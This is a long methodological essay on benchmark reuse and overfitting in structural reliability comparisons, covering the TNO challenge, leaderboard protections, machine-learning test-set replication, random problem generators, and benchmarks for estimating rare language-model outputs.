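Moustapha and colleagues later identified their own entry, which combined PC-Kriging, subset simulation with very large samples, the deviation number and the stricter combined stopping rule. They report that it was both the most accurate and the most efficient on 24 of the 27 problems. Nine equally good groups would each have come first on about three, so the result can't be due to luck.

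However, the other eight groups could keep quiet about their results, and any winning group would have had good reason to mention its win. The 24 wins show that this team did much better than eight others on these problems, but not which of the four components was responsible, because nobody entered the same method with one component changed.

Participants could not check the reference values during the challenge, and four of the 27 published entries have serious discrepancies.

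| Problem | Published failure probability | Conflicting value | Source of the conflicting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP14 (5 inputs) | 7.52·10⁻³ | 7.69·10⁻⁴ | Moustapha and colleagues |
| RP31 (2 inputs) | 1.80·10⁻⁴ | 3.20·10⁻³ | Moustapha and colleagues |
| RP55 (2 inputs) | 0.36 | 0.56 | The β printed beside it |
| RP202 (225 inputs) | 6.03·10⁻⁵ | 3.0·10⁻⁴ | The β printed beside it |

For RP31, the published function is g = 2 − u₂ + (4u₁)⁴, so the failure probability is the integral of φ(x)Φ(−2 − 256x⁴) over all x, where φ is the standard normal density. The result is about 3.2·10⁻³, which matches the value from Moustapha and colleagues but not the repository's. Integrating the published formula for RP14 gives about 8·10⁻⁴, so the repository's value is too high by a factor of about ten. The formula for RP55 gives 0.56. RP202 is a finite-element model, so it can't be checked this quickly.

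If the organisers drew their reference lines at the published values, a correct entry would appear to be wrong by 1.0 decade on RP14 and 1.25 decades on RP31. These may be typing errors on the web page, and the plots may be right. Either way, outsiders could find the discrepancies only because the organisers published the formulas.

Published problems also accumulate errors of this kind. Yeh recomputed reference probabilities with up to 10⁹ Monte Carlo samples instead of copying them, and found that one source lists the stiffness of a 56-bar truss as 2.06 GPa, a value at which the truss would almost certainly fail. The correct value is 206 GPa.

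### How hidden problems became familiar ones

The organisers announced the results in December 2019 and then released the limit-state functions, the reference solutions and the server's code. BBComp had published its functions three months earlier. Its organisers had originally wanted to keep the functions secret for some time after each contest, so that developers could test new methods on past tracks without bias. Once the code was public, a developer could run a past track as often as they liked.

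The 11 TNO problems in the 2021 comparison by Moustapha and colleagues are the 11 formulas in the challenge's first hidden set. The comparison omits the five problems in that set that need numerical models. The released formulas are much easier to reuse than the finite-element code, so studies that reuse a suite tend to drop its more realistic problems.

The 2021 comparison then recommended essentially the method that the team had entered in 2019, and the paper cites the challenge as confirmation. But the two results are not independent, because the team had already run this method on more than half of the 2021 problems and knew how it had performed. The 16 challenge problems outside the 2021 suite are a better check. The entry came first on 24 of the 27 challenge problems, so it must have come first on at least 13 of these 16.

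Anyone developing a method now has access to the formula or program for each of the 27 problems, and to a plot of g for most of them. The challenge was therefore a held-out test only for the nine groups that entered it. These problems are development problems for any later method, unless its developer has deliberately avoided them.

### How quickly does reuse spoil a suite?

The best score on hidden problems can be misleading if organisers tell entrants their scores and developers keep submitting new versions. Statisticians have worked out how misleading it can become, which depends on whether developers use earlier scores to design later methods.

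If the developer fixes all k methods before seeing any scores, the calculation from the section on authors' choices applies. For equally good methods with independent errors, n problems and a standard deviation of σ on each problem, the lowest mean error looks better than it should by at most about

σ√(2 ln k / n).

Going from 100 methods to 10,000 raises this bound by only 41%.

Now suppose the developer has one method with k optional features, none of which makes any difference on average. On a particular problem, each feature helps or hurts at random, and the effects add up. The developer scores the basic version, then k more versions, each with a different feature switched on. Finally, they build a version with only the features that raised the score.

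Each feature contributes a random amount to the error, with standard deviation σ/√k on one problem and σ/√(kn) for the mean over n problems. Choosing the better setting turns this random amount into an apparent gain of 0.8σ/√(kn) on average. All k gains point in the same direction, so together they come to

0.8σ√(k/n).

The apparent improvement no longer depends on k through a logarithm. The developer needed only k + 1 scores to design a final version that looks much better than the best of k unrelated methods but is no better on new problems. The table gives both effects for σ = 0.5 decades.

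| Problems | Methods or features | Best of k fixed methods (decades) | Features combined after scoring (decades) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 50,000 | 100 | 0.006 | 0.02 |

With 20 problems and 100 features, the final version's average error looks almost eight times smaller, even though the method has not really improved. Features of real methods interact, and some do matter, so the last column is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. But most people do develop software this way, by trying one change at a time and keeping what helps.

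The 2019 challenge avoided the problem by returning no scores. BBComp also withheld the results of standard algorithms until each contest ended, because any feedback would have given entrants information they wouldn't have with a real unknown function.

### Can organisers give feedback safely?

Two methods from machine learning allow some feedback while limiting overfitting to the hidden data. Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and colleagues (2015) proposed one in *The reusable holdout*. For each question the developer asks, an algorithm compares the answer from the developer's own development data with the answer from the organiser's hidden data. If the answers agree to within a slightly randomised threshold, the developer gets the one from the development data, which they could have computed anyway. If the answers differ by more, the developer gets the hidden answer with random noise added, and this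 uses up part of a fixed budget. The developer therefore learns very little about the hidden data unless they have already overfitted the development data.

Dwork and colleagues tried this on artificial data whose labels were coin flips, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. When an analyst repeatedly used an ordinary hidden set to choose variables, the accuracy measured on that set was about 63%. With their algorithm, it stayed near the correct 50%.

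Blum and Hardt (*The Ladder*, 2015) designed a simpler rule for contests with a public leaderboard. The leaderboard changes only when an entry beats the previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise, the entrant learns only that they fell short of that margin. They showed that the error of the best published score then grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries, even if entrants use earlier feedback to design each entry. They also described an attack on ordinary leaderboards, similar to the feature example above, in which an entrant submits random answers and combines those that scored better than chance.

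These protections need a lot of data. Suppose organisers use the Ladder with 20 reliability problems and announce an improvement only when a new method solves at least four more problems than the previous best. If two equally good methods disagree on eight of the problems, the newer one will meet that margin by chance about 14% of the time. Raising the margin to six reduces this to 3.5%, but a contest that begins with a method solving ten problems could then announce only one improvement, because a second would require solving at least 22. The reusable holdout has the same difficulty, because noise large enough to protect 20 results would hide most real differences between methods.

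### What happened to machine-learning test sets?

By the late 2010s, machine-learning researchers had been reporting results on the same few test sets for years, often after many rounds of trial and error. In theory, this could have caused severe overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) tested whether it had. They built new test sets for two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing classifiers on them.

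Accuracy on the new images was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. But the order of the classifiers hardly changed, and those with the best original scores tended to lose the least. A lead of one point on the old images corresponded to a lead of about 1.7 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet. If the progress on the old images had come from years of tuning to them, these leads should have shrunk.

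Roelofs, Shankar, Recht and colleagues (2019) found much the same in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which examined more than 100 contests on the platform Kaggle. Entrants see a public score throughout a contest, but a separate set of data, used only once, decides the winner. The public and final scores mostly agreed, and there was little sign of substantial overfitting.

Later work explained part of this. Engstrom, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop on ImageNet to a subtle bias in how the replication had selected its images. After they corrected for it, about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Mania, Miller, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, pointed out that image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. When errors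 are highly correlated, a classifier is less likely to come first by luck, as in the earlier calculation with correlated settings.

Newer results are less reassuring. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems in the style of a widely used arithmetic test. Several families of language models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, although the leading models showed little drop. The old problems were public, and some models had probably been trained on them.

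In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025) described a different weakness. They studied a ranking in which users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of their models and published only the best score. Meta had tested 27 before one release. The organisers of the ranking disputed parts of the analysis. TNO's rule of one registration per person addresses this kind of selection, but keeping the test questions secret does not.

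### Would a suite of twenty problems hold up as well?

The image results don't transfer easily to reliability. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, and the table above shows how much protection that gives. With 20 problems, the same amount of trial and error can distort the results 50 times as much. Repeated runs don't help, for the reason given in the previous section. One of the contests that Roelofs and colleagues studied illustrates this. It had about 4,000 test examples from only seven people, and an unusually large gap between public and final scores.

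Reliability developers also see more than a score. They know the formula for g, the reference probability and often the positions of the design points, so they can fit a method to a published problem without trial and error. In this respect, the familiar reliability functions resemble the public arithmetic problems more than a hidden test set.

There are reasons for optimism too. Many active-learning methods are similar and probably fail on the same problems, which limits how far one can lead the others by luck. Differences between reliability methods can also be very large. Even a good deal of tuning will not account for an advantage of two decades on a whole class of problems, whereas selection alone may account for a lead of 0.2 decades on 20 problems. The machine-learning evidence therefore gives some support for trusting large differences in published reliability comparisons, but very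 little for trusting the exact order of the leading methods.

Researchers could partly test for tuning with little effort by comparing how methods developed since 2020 rank on the 11 much-used TNO formulas and on the challenge's numerical problems, which developers have had less reason to tune to. A method that did well on the formulas and badly on the numerical problems might have been tuned to the formulas, or it might just be poor at finite-element models, and the comparison couldn't show which.

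A proper replication would need new problems of the same kind as the old ones. Recht and colleagues could build new test sets because the creators of the originals had described how they collected and labelled their images. TNO's team picked 27 problems by hand, and there is no written procedure for producing another 27 like them. An organiser who wanted a new hidden set every year would first have to define a family of problems to draw it from.

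## Can randomly generated problems give a fairer test?

An organiser who has a written procedure for producing test problems can draw new ones whenever the old ones become familiar. Such a procedure is a problem generator. To be useful for comparing reliability methods, it has to supply:

- new problems on demand, which no developer can have tuned a method to individually;
- a reference probability for each problem;
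- settings that make the problems harder or easier in a known way;
- a declared family, meaning a statement of which problems the generator can draw and how likely each kind is.

The reference probability is the hardest part of a new problem to supply. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, a Monte Carlo reference with a relative standard error of 1% takes 10¹⁰ evaluations of g, so a hundred new problems would take 10¹². The practical solution is to construct each problem so that its failure probability is known from the start.

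A declared family also makes it safer to check a ranking by resampling the problems, because generated problems are independent draws from that family, while hand-picked problems are not drawn from any clear population.

### Random shifts and rotations in optimisation

Researchers who compare optimisation methods have used randomised problems since 2009. Their standard suite, BBOB, has 24 functions, and each method must find the lowest value of each function. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) describes the software that runs the tests. The software creates versions of each function, called instances, by randomly shifting and, in most cases, rotating it. A typical comparison uses 5 to 15 instances of each function.

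Hansen and colleagues do not consider the exact position of a function's lowest point a defining feature, so the software moves it. They expect this to average away irrelevant details and reduce overfitting. Unlike the contests with hidden problems, COCO makes its functions public. By 2019, researchers had contributed results from more than 200 experiments, according to the GECCO (2019) workshop page.

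Without random shifts, many older test functions have their lowest point at zero, the exact centre of the search region. In *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, Kůdela (2023) tested 90 optimisation methods for bias towards this centre. Each method ran on 13 such standard functions with 30 variables, then ran again after every function was moved by 10% of its range. A sound method should do about equally well both times. Kůdela divided the error on each shifted function by the error on the original, took the geometric mean of these ratios over the 13 functions, and counted any method with a mean above 10 as biased.

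Of the 90 methods, 47 failed this test. The threshold of 10 is somewhat arbitrary, but 41 of the 47 had ratios above 100. The Runge Kutta Optimizer, from 2021, had a ratio of about 74,000, while differential evolution, from 1997, had a ratio of 0.97. One of the 13 functions has its lowest point far from the centre. On that function, the Runge Kutta Optimizer did about equally well before and after the shift, which is what we would expect if centre bias explains the other results. The earliest biased method was from 2012, and most of the recent methods were biased. These published methods had done well mainly because most of the test functions happen to have their lowest points near the centre, and a simple shift was enough to reveal this.

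Reliability researchers can copy the rotations but not the shifts, because moving a failure region nearer to the origin or further away changes its probability. A method that starts its search at the origin also uses real knowledge, since the input density is highest there. Rotations help because many familiar failure regions lie along an axis or at exactly 45 degrees to one, which is as arbitrary as a test function having its lowest point at zero.

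The BBOB instances also show that random transformations can unintentionally change how well an algorithm performs. In *BBOB Instance Analysis*, Long, Vermetten and colleagues (2022) generated 500 instances of each function and ran eight algorithms 50 times on every five-variable instance. Only random search performed nearly the same on all instances of a function. Some algorithms that should not be affected by shifts and rotations did significantly better on some instances than on others.

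Long and colleagues suspect that the edges of the search region are partly responsible. BBOB's designers intended the functions for searches without limits, but users usually search between −5 and 5 in each variable. For most functions, the software places the lowest point at random between −4 and 4 in each variable, so few functions in the suite have their lowest point near an edge. With 20 variables, this smaller region takes up only about 1% of the search region's volume. Rotating a reliability problem avoids this difficulty, because the space of normally distributed inputs has no edges.

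### New programs every year

RERS, a yearly challenge in software verification, goes further and generates its problems from scratch. Participants must decide whether computer programs have certain properties, such as being able to reach a particular error. RERS (2019) explains that the organisers generate new programs for each challenge to minimise the risk that tools overfit to a fixed pool. The organisers can also adjust the difficulty in several ways.

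The organisers know the right answers because they build each program from a model whose properties they can establish, expanding it through steps that preserve those properties. The final program may be very hard to analyse, but it has the same answers as the model. Participants submit only their answers, and the organisers publish the solutions afterwards.

The same approach would work in reliability. An organiser could start with a problem whose failure probability is known and change it in ways that don't affect that probability, such as rotating the inputs. The starting problem could even be a finite-element model, because the long computation of its reference probability would be needed only once, however many variants were produced. The variants would all have essentially the same failure region, so they should count as little more than one problem in a ranking.

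### Are there generators for reliability problems?

Problem generators seem to be rare in structural reliability, and none appears to be in common use. The 20 problems of Moustapha and colleagues and the other suites described so far are all fixed lists. The nearest equivalents are functions with a free parameter, such as the planes and spheres of the Engineering Risk Analysis Group. An author can vary the parameter, but nobody has specified a distribution to draw it from.

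Reliability problems with random fields, which represent material properties that vary randomly from place to place, aren't generators, because only the inputs are random and g stays the same. An organiser could turn such a problem into a generator by also drawing the structure's shape or the field's smoothness at random. Each new problem would then need its own lengthy reference computation, as would most problems that use a randomly chosen neural network as g.

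### Building a generator

A generator with exact answers needs only a few lines of code. Choose k perpendicular directions a₁, …, a_k, each of length 1, and a distance b_i for each. Let the system fail when u extends at least b_i in direction a_i, for any i:

g(u) = min(b₁ − a₁·u, …, b_k − a_k·u).

The quantity a_i·u measures how far u extends in direction a_i. As the directions are perpendicular, these k quantities are independent standard normal variables. The system is safe only if every one of them stays below its distance, so

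p = 1 − Φ(b₁)Φ(b₂)…Φ(b_k).

When the failure regions are at distances of 3.5, 4 and 4.5, the failure probability is 2.68·10⁻⁴. A method that finds only the nearest region gives 2.33·10⁻⁴, which is 13% too low, while one that finds only the farthest gives 3.4·10⁻⁶, which is too low by a factor of 79.

The generator rotates the problem at random. It fills k columns with normal random numbers, one row for each input, then makes the columns perpendicular and of length 1 and uses them as the directions. The failure probability stays the same, but the regions no longer line up with individual inputs. This could matter for the modified version of subset simulation, which treats each input separately.

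An organiser can also choose the failure probability p first and calculate the distances from it. If region i is to have a share s_i of p, with the shares adding up to 1, the generator sets each distance b_i so that Φ(b_i) = (1 − p)^(s_i). The product of these terms is exactly 1 − p. For p = 10⁻⁶ and shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, the distances are about 4.8, 5.1 and 5.2. With ten equal shares, a method that finds only one region gives an estimate that is too low by a factor of ten. The shares therefore determine how large a method's error is when it misses a region.

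The problems generated so far are still too easy for FORM. All the boundaries are flat, so adding up FORM's estimates for the three regions in the example gives the right answer to within 0.003%. Only three directions matter, even with 100 inputs.

Replacing one of the planes with a sphere helps with both faults. The sphere is defined in ten perpendicular directions that don't affect the other regions, and the system fails if the part of u in those directions is longer than 5.96. The chi-squared distribution gives a probability of 10⁻⁴ for this, whereas FORM gives 1.2·10⁻⁹. The new region is independent of the others, so the total failure probability is still exactly 1 minus the product of the probabilities of avoiding each region.

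### Changing g without changing the answer

The generated g also has a convenient shape, because it falls steadily towards the most important region. Multiplying g by a function c(u) that is positive everywhere can change this shape. The product has the same sign as g at every point, so the failure region and its probability stay the same, but the intermediate levels that guide subset simulation move.

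Suppose the generator divides only the third component of the example by 100:

min(3.5 − a₁·u, 4 − a₂·u, (4.5 − a₃·u)/100).

This is the original g multiplied by a positive function, the ratio of the new values to the old. The table shows the proportion of inputs below each level that lie beyond the two nearer planes, after the level has moved those planes towards the origin.

| Inputs below the level | Original g | Third component divided by 100 |
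|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 97% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 28% |
| 0.027% (failure) | 99% | 99% |

With the original g, the samples concentrate near the right regions from the start, but with the new one they first move towards the farthest region, which has only about 1% of the failure probability. If subset simulation starts with 1,000 samples, an average of 0.3 will be on the two nearer sides at the first level, so about three runs in four begin with none there. Later random walks may find those regions. If they don't, the run will estimate the failure probability as about 3.4·10⁻⁶, which is 1.9 decades too low.

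Breitung's counterexamples work this way, but a generator can produce the same effect in random directions, with any number of inputs and a known answer. It can also vary the strength of the effect. For example, c(u) = exp(λh(u)) is positive for any function h, so the generator can draw a smooth h at random and increase λ from zero. If two methods do equally well at λ = 0 and one gets worse as λ grows, that method depends on a convenient g.

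The extra parameter m in the Engineering Risk Analysis Group's sphere problem already works like this, though the group doesn't describe it this way. At m = 2, the function is the obvious choice for a sphere of radius r, 1 − |u|²/r², multiplied by a factor that stays between 1/2 and 3/2.

The multiplier has to vary from place to place in a way that changes the order of the values. Subset simulation, for instance, would produce exactly the same run if g were replaced by its cube and the random numbers were kept the same. The method uses only the ranks of the samples to set its thresholds, and cubing doesn't change the ranks.

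Cubing does affect other methods. On a flat boundary, the usual FORM search reaches the design point in one step, but with g³ each step covers only a third of the remaining distance. A surrogate fitted to g³ also has to reproduce a function that barely changes near the boundary, where accuracy matters most. A generator could therefore include both kinds of change, with results reported separately for each.

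### The family is still a choice

Someone has to decide how many regions the problems have, how far away they are and how often g is misleading. Drawing everything uniformly at random can skew the problems in unexpected ways. Vermetten, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *MA-BBOB*, found this when they built a generator that blends the 24 BBOB functions with random weights. If they had drawn the weights uniformly, nearly every function would have contributed to every blend. Some of the 24 have many local low points, so the generator would almost never have produced a problem with only one. They therefore set the smaller weights to zero, which leaves an average of 3.6 functions in each blend.

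The reliability generator has a similar problem. Suppose it draws the distances to five failure regions uniformly between 3 and 6. Because the normal distribution falls off so steeply, the nearest region will typically hold about 80% of the failure probability, and a method that finds only that region will give an estimate about 0.1 decades too low. If the generator instead gives each region an equal share of the probability, the same method's estimate will be too low by a factor of five. Both versions have five regions in random directions, but the first favours local methods and the second favours methods that search widely.

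A generator makes this choice explicit, though it can't remove it. A critic who thinks the distances favour local methods can edit one line of code, rerun the comparison and see whether the ranking changes. With a hand-picked suite, the critic would have to find or invent new problems and compute their reference probabilities.

### Can developers tune a method to a generator?

Methods can still overfit to a random problem generator, because new problems from the same family share the family's regularities. For example, a method written for the perpendicular planes above might find the nearest region, search only at right angles to it for the next, and add up Φ(−b_i). It would score almost perfectly on every problem the basic generator could draw, in any rotation, but could fail badly if two regions were not perpendicular.

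Vermetten and colleagues provide some evidence of this from optimisation. They considered algorithm selectors, which use measured features of a problem to predict which optimisation algorithm will do best on it. Researchers often train a selector on some instances of the BBOB functions and test it on other instances of the same functions. Vermetten and colleagues warn that this probably overstates how good the selector is, because the instances are so similar. Selectors tend to do poorly when researchers test them on a function left out of the training set.

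Vermetten and colleagues then trained a selector on the BBOB functions and tested it on blends from their generator. It did worse than using the same algorithm every time. This was partly because that algorithm was much stronger than the other four, but removing it did not significantly improve the selector's ability to generalise. So even blends of the training functions differed enough from the originals to hurt the selector's performance.

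For reliability methods, this suggests withholding some kinds of problem in the family from developers, as well as individual problems. A developer might tune on planes while the organiser tests on planes, spheres and regions that overlap at odd angles. A method that does well only on the planes has probably been tuned to their rules. Organisers would also need to add new kinds of region occasionally, or developers would eventually learn all of them.

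Authors who run a generator themselves can still select favourable results. A generator produces its problems from a starting number, the seed, and an author could try 20 seeds and report the best. If the difference between two equally good methods varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 0.5 decades, picking the best of 20 seeds gives one method an apparent advantage of about 0.09 decades when each seed generates 100 problems, and about 0.21 decades when each generates 20. Someone else should therefore choose the seed after the author has fixed the method. A public lottery number drawn on an agreed date could serve as the seed, and nobody would have to keep it secret.

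### Do random problems resemble real structures?

Muñoz and Smith-Miles, in *Generating New Space-Filling Test Instances for Continuous Black-Box Optimization*, cite earlier work by Hooker for what is probably the most serious objection, that randomly generated problems lack diversity and rarely resemble real ones. Engineers don't design structures that fail beyond three perpendicular planes, so a ranking of methods on such problems can't be assumed to hold for bridges.

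Rotation can remove structure that real problems have. In many engineering models, a few inputs, such as the main load, matter much more than the rest. A method that finds and concentrates on these inputs is using a real property of the models. After a random rotation, every input matters a little, and the method loses its advantage. Hansen and colleagues leave open which regularities are common in real optimisation problems, and the same uncertainty applies to reliability problems. A sensible compromise is to run every problem both with and without rotation and report the difference.

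Muñoz and Smith-Miles also argue against relying only on real problems, because these reflect current and past applications and may not prepare a method for future ones. Real problems are also scarce and slow to evaluate. RERS combined the two approaches in 2019 by adding programs that its generator had expanded from real models of the control software in chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. The organiser of a reliability comparison could similarly measure how many failure regions a set of engineering models has, how curved the regions' boundaries are and how many inputs matter, and then set the generator to match. Nobody seems to have made such measurements on a large scale, so for now the settings would be guesses.

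### What does the no-free-lunch theorem imply?

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, to argue that no comparison can find a better method. Roughly, the theorems apply to methods that search a finite set of inputs and never evaluate the same input twice. All such methods perform equally well on average over all possible functions, if every function is equally likely.

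For example, suppose exactly one of a million inputs fails, and each is equally likely to be that one. A method that evaluates 1,000 different inputs then has a one in a thousand chance of finding the failure, whichever inputs it chooses. Earlier results can't improve its choices, because a safe result at one input leaves all the untested inputs equally likely to fail.

Real limit-state functions have patterns that nearly all the functions in the theorem's average lack. Nearby inputs tend to give similar results, and g often falls on the way to failure. For example, a beam that holds easily under a certain load will almost certainly hold under a slightly smaller one. Reliability methods work because of these patterns. A method can therefore do better than its competitors on every structure an engineer will ever analyse and do worse only on functions that look like random noise.

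The theorem rules out the claim that a method is better on all problems. It doesn't imply that comparisons are pointless, or that a method that wins on one realistic family must lose on another. An author who says that a method is better has to say on which problems, and declaring a family is a precise way to do so. The theorem doesn't help the author choose the family.

### Mapping which problems a suite covers

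Whatever the family, an organiser will want to know which kinds of problem the suite still lacks. Smith-Miles and Muñoz, in *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing*, describe a way to find out:

1. Run several methods on many problems, and measure features of each problem that might make it easy or hard.
2. Choose the features that best explain the results, and use them to place every problem as a point on a two-dimensional map.
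3. Calculate the limits of the map, beyond which no problem can exist.
4. Mark each method's footprint, the area where it can be expected to perform well.
5. Look for empty areas, create problems that fall there, and repeat.

A footprint is more informative than an average score, because two methods with the same average might succeed on the same problems or on completely different ones. In the second case, an engineer would want both methods. The map also shows when a suite has many problems of one kind and none of another.

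Muñoz and Smith-Miles applied this to BBOB. They took 30 instances of each of the 24 functions in nine different dimensions from 2 to 100, for a total of 6,480 problems. They had found in an earlier study that the standard problems cluster in certain parts of the map. Random instances had not solved this, because a shifted and rotated function usually stays close to the original. Dietrich and Mersmann, in *Increasing the Diversity of Benchmark Function Sets Through Affine Recombination* (2022), also found that the BBOB functions do not represent all possible functions, but they credit the random instances with discouraging developers from adapting methods too closely to the suite.

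To fill the gaps, Muñoz and Smith-Miles used genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and recombines formulas and keeps those that come closest to a chosen point on the map. The new functions were more diverse than the old ones and harder for the three algorithms tested, but Muñoz and Smith-Miles acknowledge that they were also unlike typical problems. An area of the map may be empty because researchers overlooked it or because no real problem belongs there, and the map alone isn't enough to tell which.

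The map also omits some differences between problems. Muñoz and Smith-Miles reduced 33 features to eight and then to two coordinates, which kept 51% of the variation in the eight. Two problems that lie side by side on the map may therefore differ in some important way. They may also differ in features that nobody thought to measure.

*instancespace* (2025), which presents software for instance space analysis, mentions applications in autonomous driving, sports timetabling, surrogate modelling and other fields, but not in structural reliability. The earlier table, which sorted the problems of Moustapha and colleagues by number of inputs and failure probability, was a crude version of such an analysis. Its cell for problems with both many inputs and very rare failures was empty. The generator described above could fill that cell, for example with problems that have 50 inputs and a failure probability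 of 10⁻⁶.

The features are harder to choose in reliability than in optimisation. Optimisation researchers usually calculate them from a sample of function values spread over the search region. In a reliability problem with p = 10⁻⁶, a thousand random inputs will almost certainly all be safe, and they may not show how many failure regions there are. An organiser who generated the problems can use the number of regions, the distances and the strength of the multiplier as features, but an engineer with a new model doesn't know these values.

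Vermetten and colleagues ran into a milder form of this difficulty. A selector given the weights their generator had used chose algorithms better than one given features measured from samples, even with 1,000 samples per variable. An organiser can therefore use a map to find gaps in a suite, but an engineer may not be able to tell where a new structure belongs on the map.

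## How sound are the existing tests for rare language-model outputs?

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. In the simplest case, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit. The probability that a random input produces a chosen target token may be far too small to measure by trying inputs at random. Estimating this probability is a reliability problem. If g is the highest logit among the other tokens minus the target's logit, the model outputs the target when g ≤ 0.

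*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced a test set of such problems and compared four methods on it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) later tested a new method on the same set and found a different ranking. Both papers include more precautions against overfitting than most of the reliability papers described so far, so their disagreement shows what can still go wrong.

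### The test set

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers (the standard design for language models), with one, two and four layers. For each model, they drew inputs from eight distributions. One, called hex, produces random hexadecimal characters. Three others produce Python tokens ending in a colon, random English words, and text that starts with "He screamed" or "She screamed" and continues in capitals. In all eight, each token is independent of the others.

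The reference probabilities come from running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution and counting how often each token came out. The 256 target tokens for each model and distribution are a random sample of those with a reference probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. This gives up to 6,144 rare-output problems, because the hex distribution did not always have enough eligible tokens. The methods had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many calls, plain Monte Carlo would produce a target with probability 10⁻⁵ at least once in about half of all attempts, but a target with probability 10⁻⁷ in fewer than 1%.

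The four methods were:

- ITGIS (independent token gradient importance sampling) chooses each input token separately and favours tokens that, judging by the model's gradients, will raise the target's logit.
- MHIS (Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling) takes a random walk through whole inputs and favours those with a high target logit, so it can exploit combinations of tokens.
- QLD (quadratic logit decomposition) records the model's internal activations just before the output layer, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. From 2¹⁶ real activations it gets 2³² artificial ones.
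- GLD (Gaussian logit difference) is a simple baseline that assumes a normal distribution for the gap between the target's logit and the highest one.

ITGIS and MHIS must find actual inputs that produce the target output, and they estimate a probability of zero if they find none. QLD and GLD extrapolate from ordinary inputs.

These tests avoid several of the faults described in earlier sections. The target tokens are a random sample, so nobody could choose the ones that suited a method, and there are thousands of them instead of five or ten. Wu and Hilton also ran their methods on only four of the eight distributions during development, and finalised the methods before testing them on the other four.

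Importance sampling's win also went against the preferences of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains that the organisation is more interested in methods like QLD, because for some models nobody could ever find an input that produces the target. This preference did affect which methods ARC tested. ARC says that more advanced samplers might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS but that it did not implement them, so the comparison may understate what sampling can do.

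### What the split still protects

Parulekar and Liu reused the eight distributions, the reference probabilities and the split. Their method, GA-AMLS, is closely related to subset simulation. It fits a heavy-tailed probability distribution to 65,536 recorded activations, starts from 2,000 samples, keeps the best 40% at each stage and uses random walks of 900 steps. It searches only among activations, so it doesn't need to find an input.

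Like Wu and Hilton, Parulekar and Liu ran their method only on the first four distributions during development. But when Wu and Hilton set the other four aside, no results on them existed. By 2026, the older methods' results on each were public. The split still prevents trial and error on the last four if developers keep to it, which readers have to take on trust, but developers can still design a method around published results. Parulekar and Liu have now published losses for all eight distributions, so the next developer will know even more. The section on hidden problems describes the consequences.

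Their own results show little sign of overfitting to the development distributions. Under a loss that treats over- and underestimates alike, GA-AMLS beat QLD in ten of the twelve combinations of model and development distribution, and in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test distribution. With hex excluded, which was unusually hard for GA-AMLS, its average loss was about a fifth of QLD's on the development distributions and about a third on the test distributions. The smaller advantage on the test distributions might be due to tuning, but three distributions against four are too few to tell.

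The split doesn't cover everything in the first paper either. ITGIS and MHIS have a temperature setting, which controls how strongly they favour inputs with a high target logit. Wu and Hilton tuned it on all eight distributions, using tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, so the last four distributions were held out from the design of the methods but not from this tuning. The leak is small, since the tuning tokens were all more common than the test tokens and tuning one setting allows little overfitting.

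Parulekar and Liu used the same range of probabilities, with 100 random tokens, to choose their random walk and the distribution they fit to the activations. They point out that plain Monte Carlo can measure such probabilities with modest compute, so a user with a new model could tune in the same way. This is an advantage over tuning on the test range, but the best settings at 10⁻⁴ may not be the best at 10⁻⁹. An importance sampler generally has to push its inputs further to reach a rarer target, so a temperature that works well for the tuning tokens may not push the inputs far enough for the rarest test tokens. Parulekar and Liu reused the old temperatures for ITGIS and MHIS, which may be one reason both so often returned zero.

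The methods also no longer had equal computing budgets. GA-AMLS makes no more model calls than QLD, since both start from the same recorded activations. But reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 stages, each with 2,000 samples and 900 steps, or about 40 million evaluations of the model's output layer. Parulekar and Liu report that GA-AMLS takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each token, and three to seven times as long as ITGIS and MHIS. Nobody has tested whether the importance samplers would return fewer zeros if they ran for as long as GA-AMLS.

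### How a fit to the answers changes the ranking

Wu and Hilton scored estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If p is the reference probability and p̂ the estimate, the loss is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

This error measure is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio between the estimated and true probabilities, so an error by a factor of ten is penalized the same at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. However, it is infinite when p̂ = 0, so a single zero estimate among 256 tokens would make a method's average infinite.

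They dealt with this by transforming the estimates before scoring them. Each estimate x became axᶜ + b, with a, b and c chosen separately for each method and distribution to minimize the loss. They scored each token using constants fitted to the other 255, so ordinary overfitting is not much of a concern with only three constants. But the fit uses the other tokens' reference probabilities, which a user wouldn't have.

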